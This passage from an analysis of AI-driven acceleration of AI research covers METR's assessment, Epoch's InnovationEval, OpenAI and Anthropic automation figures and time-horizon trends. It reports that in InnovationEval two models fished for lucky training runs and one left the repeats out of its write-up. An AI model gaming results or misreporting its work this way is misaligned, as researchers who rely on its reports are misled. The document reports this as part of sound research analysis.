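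Outsiders can't check the central finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz believes the finding but concedes that the released models alone would also fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Only the unreleased models make that explanation implausible.

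A doubled pace is also different from a pace that keeps doubling. For that, better models must speed up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner, again and again. Suppose the first doubling of capabilities takes 12 months. If each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits into

$$\frac{12}{1-0.8} = 60 \text{ months}$$

until something outside the formula, such as a physical limit, intervenes. If each takes 10% longer instead, the tenth alone takes 28 months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence, AI far beyond human level, could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, and calls that extrapolation naive. Davidson thinks it "could go either way". Even without compounding, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

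### Research judgement

An automated researcher also has to choose good questions and notice when a result is wrong. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, says research still gets stuck wherever models have worse judgement or can't check themselves. In the same conversation, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten described the opposing view that once an agent is even slightly better than every human at AI research, a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies, and having that many would outweigh every other bottleneck.

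Epoch AI tested the whole process with InnovationEval (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain, but its version trained more slowly. With equal training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain.

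Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one came out well by luck, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeats out of its write-up. People who rely on such a researcher would have to check everything it reports, so the work that was supposed to be automatic would still need human labour. A lack of ideas was only part of the problem, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 still could not fully match the paper, even though it was probably in their training data.

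The test is demanding, though. Most published methods fail when somebody else tries them, and Epoch chose one that had worked. An average researcher with the same computing time would probably not have matched that method. The test also covered only one task, and the two models that had to invent a method were several months old.

METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement. In one, the models designed new AI tests for METR to use, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR rated the newer models' designs, including those of Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In Anthropic's internal results, Claude's choice of the next step at difficult moments in real research matched a human's judgement 51% of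 the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Models are clearly weak at judgement, but they are improving too quickly for anyone to treat that weakness as permanent.

### Steps that need the outside world

Even complete automation of AI research might not produce an AI that is good at everything. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody becomes good at a task without practice, and that for most work the material to practise on doesn't exist. The internet has millions of finished programs, but hardly any step-by-step records of how people win over a customer or run a ministry. Simulations won't help much if the right answer depends on how real customers or voters react. Models would then have to learn by working in the economy, at the economy's pace. At one company Reed cites, which builds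 training exercises for AI laboratories, an engineer spends about a week correcting each failure.

Part of his argument is weaker than it was in May. He used board games to show that advice falls far short of skill, and by November models were learning a board game by playing it. Models have also repeatedly picked up abilities that nobody trained separately. But a card game gives a score within hours, while a new drug or a military strategy may take years to show whether it worked. His argument also applies much less to AI research itself, where most experiments run on computers. AI could therefore greatly speed up its own development and still have to wait for clinical trials.

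### What the laboratories' figures measure

In October 2025 Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The forecast came true only narrowly, since OpenAI judged its own result and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a human to intervene at least once. It still did better than the famous older forecasts, none of which came true on time.

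OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, measured how often agents finish without help. EconoTimes gives the estimates:

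| Type of task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These are success rates on tasks that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. At a 46% success rate, people still have a lot to do. If a project consists of five such tasks, and success on each is independent of the others, agents would finish all five unaided about 2% of the time.

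Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records. One copy of Claude studied how staff had done them, and another graded how much the AI had contributed. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the share led by Claude was below 1% in February, and that AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

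Amdahl's law gives a rough check on these numbers. If the 26% had taken no time, research would have been only $1/(1-0.26) \approx 1.35$ times as fast. A doubled pace in October therefore requires large savings on the work people still led, a further rise in Claude's share after August, or some cause other than automation. Large savings on the work people led are quite possible, but the 26% doesn't measure them.

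METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to The Next Web, it has been doubling about every four months, or growing roughly eightfold a year. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that METR had put the horizon at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the longest that METR's tasks could then measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since added much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Seven more doublings at the same pace would take the horizon from 16 hours to about 2,000 hours, a working year, by autumn 2028.

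The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would shift the 2028 date by about five months. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

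The larger doubt is whether checkable tasks resemble real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths projected from METR's trend with the lengths of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside companies. The projected lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would lag the trend by about 20 months if the gap stayed the same, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

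### Signs to watch for

If only one insight is missing, finding it should improve nearly everything at once, including memory and judgement, and put one company far ahead of its rivals. If many obstacles remain, progress should stay uneven, and each gain should expose another weak point. The evidence so far fits the view that many obstacles remain better. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about level in November. But these figures can't rule out a single missing insight, because it wouldn't affect them until someone found it.

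The tasks that agents do worst are more informative than the average across tasks. If success at writing serving code rose from 25% to 90% in a few months, along with everything else, that would be strong evidence that the last 10% was disappearing. It would also be strong evidence if a model matched the human method in a new version of InnovationEval and reported its results honestly. A laboratory whose labour grew tenfold while its chips grew no faster than before would provide good evidence on the dispute over computing power. Under the simple formula, its research would go 1.8 times as fast if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 3.2 times as fast if $\sigma$ is 1.

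Until such results appear, a wide range of takeoff speeds remains reasonable. Research at one leading company has probably sped up already, perhaps twofold, so a forecast that assumes the old pace for decades needs a reason to expect a slowdown. A forecast of superintelligence within months of automated research depends on two things nobody has yet shown: AI that can do the last part of the work, and a speed-up that keeps compounding when chips are scarce.
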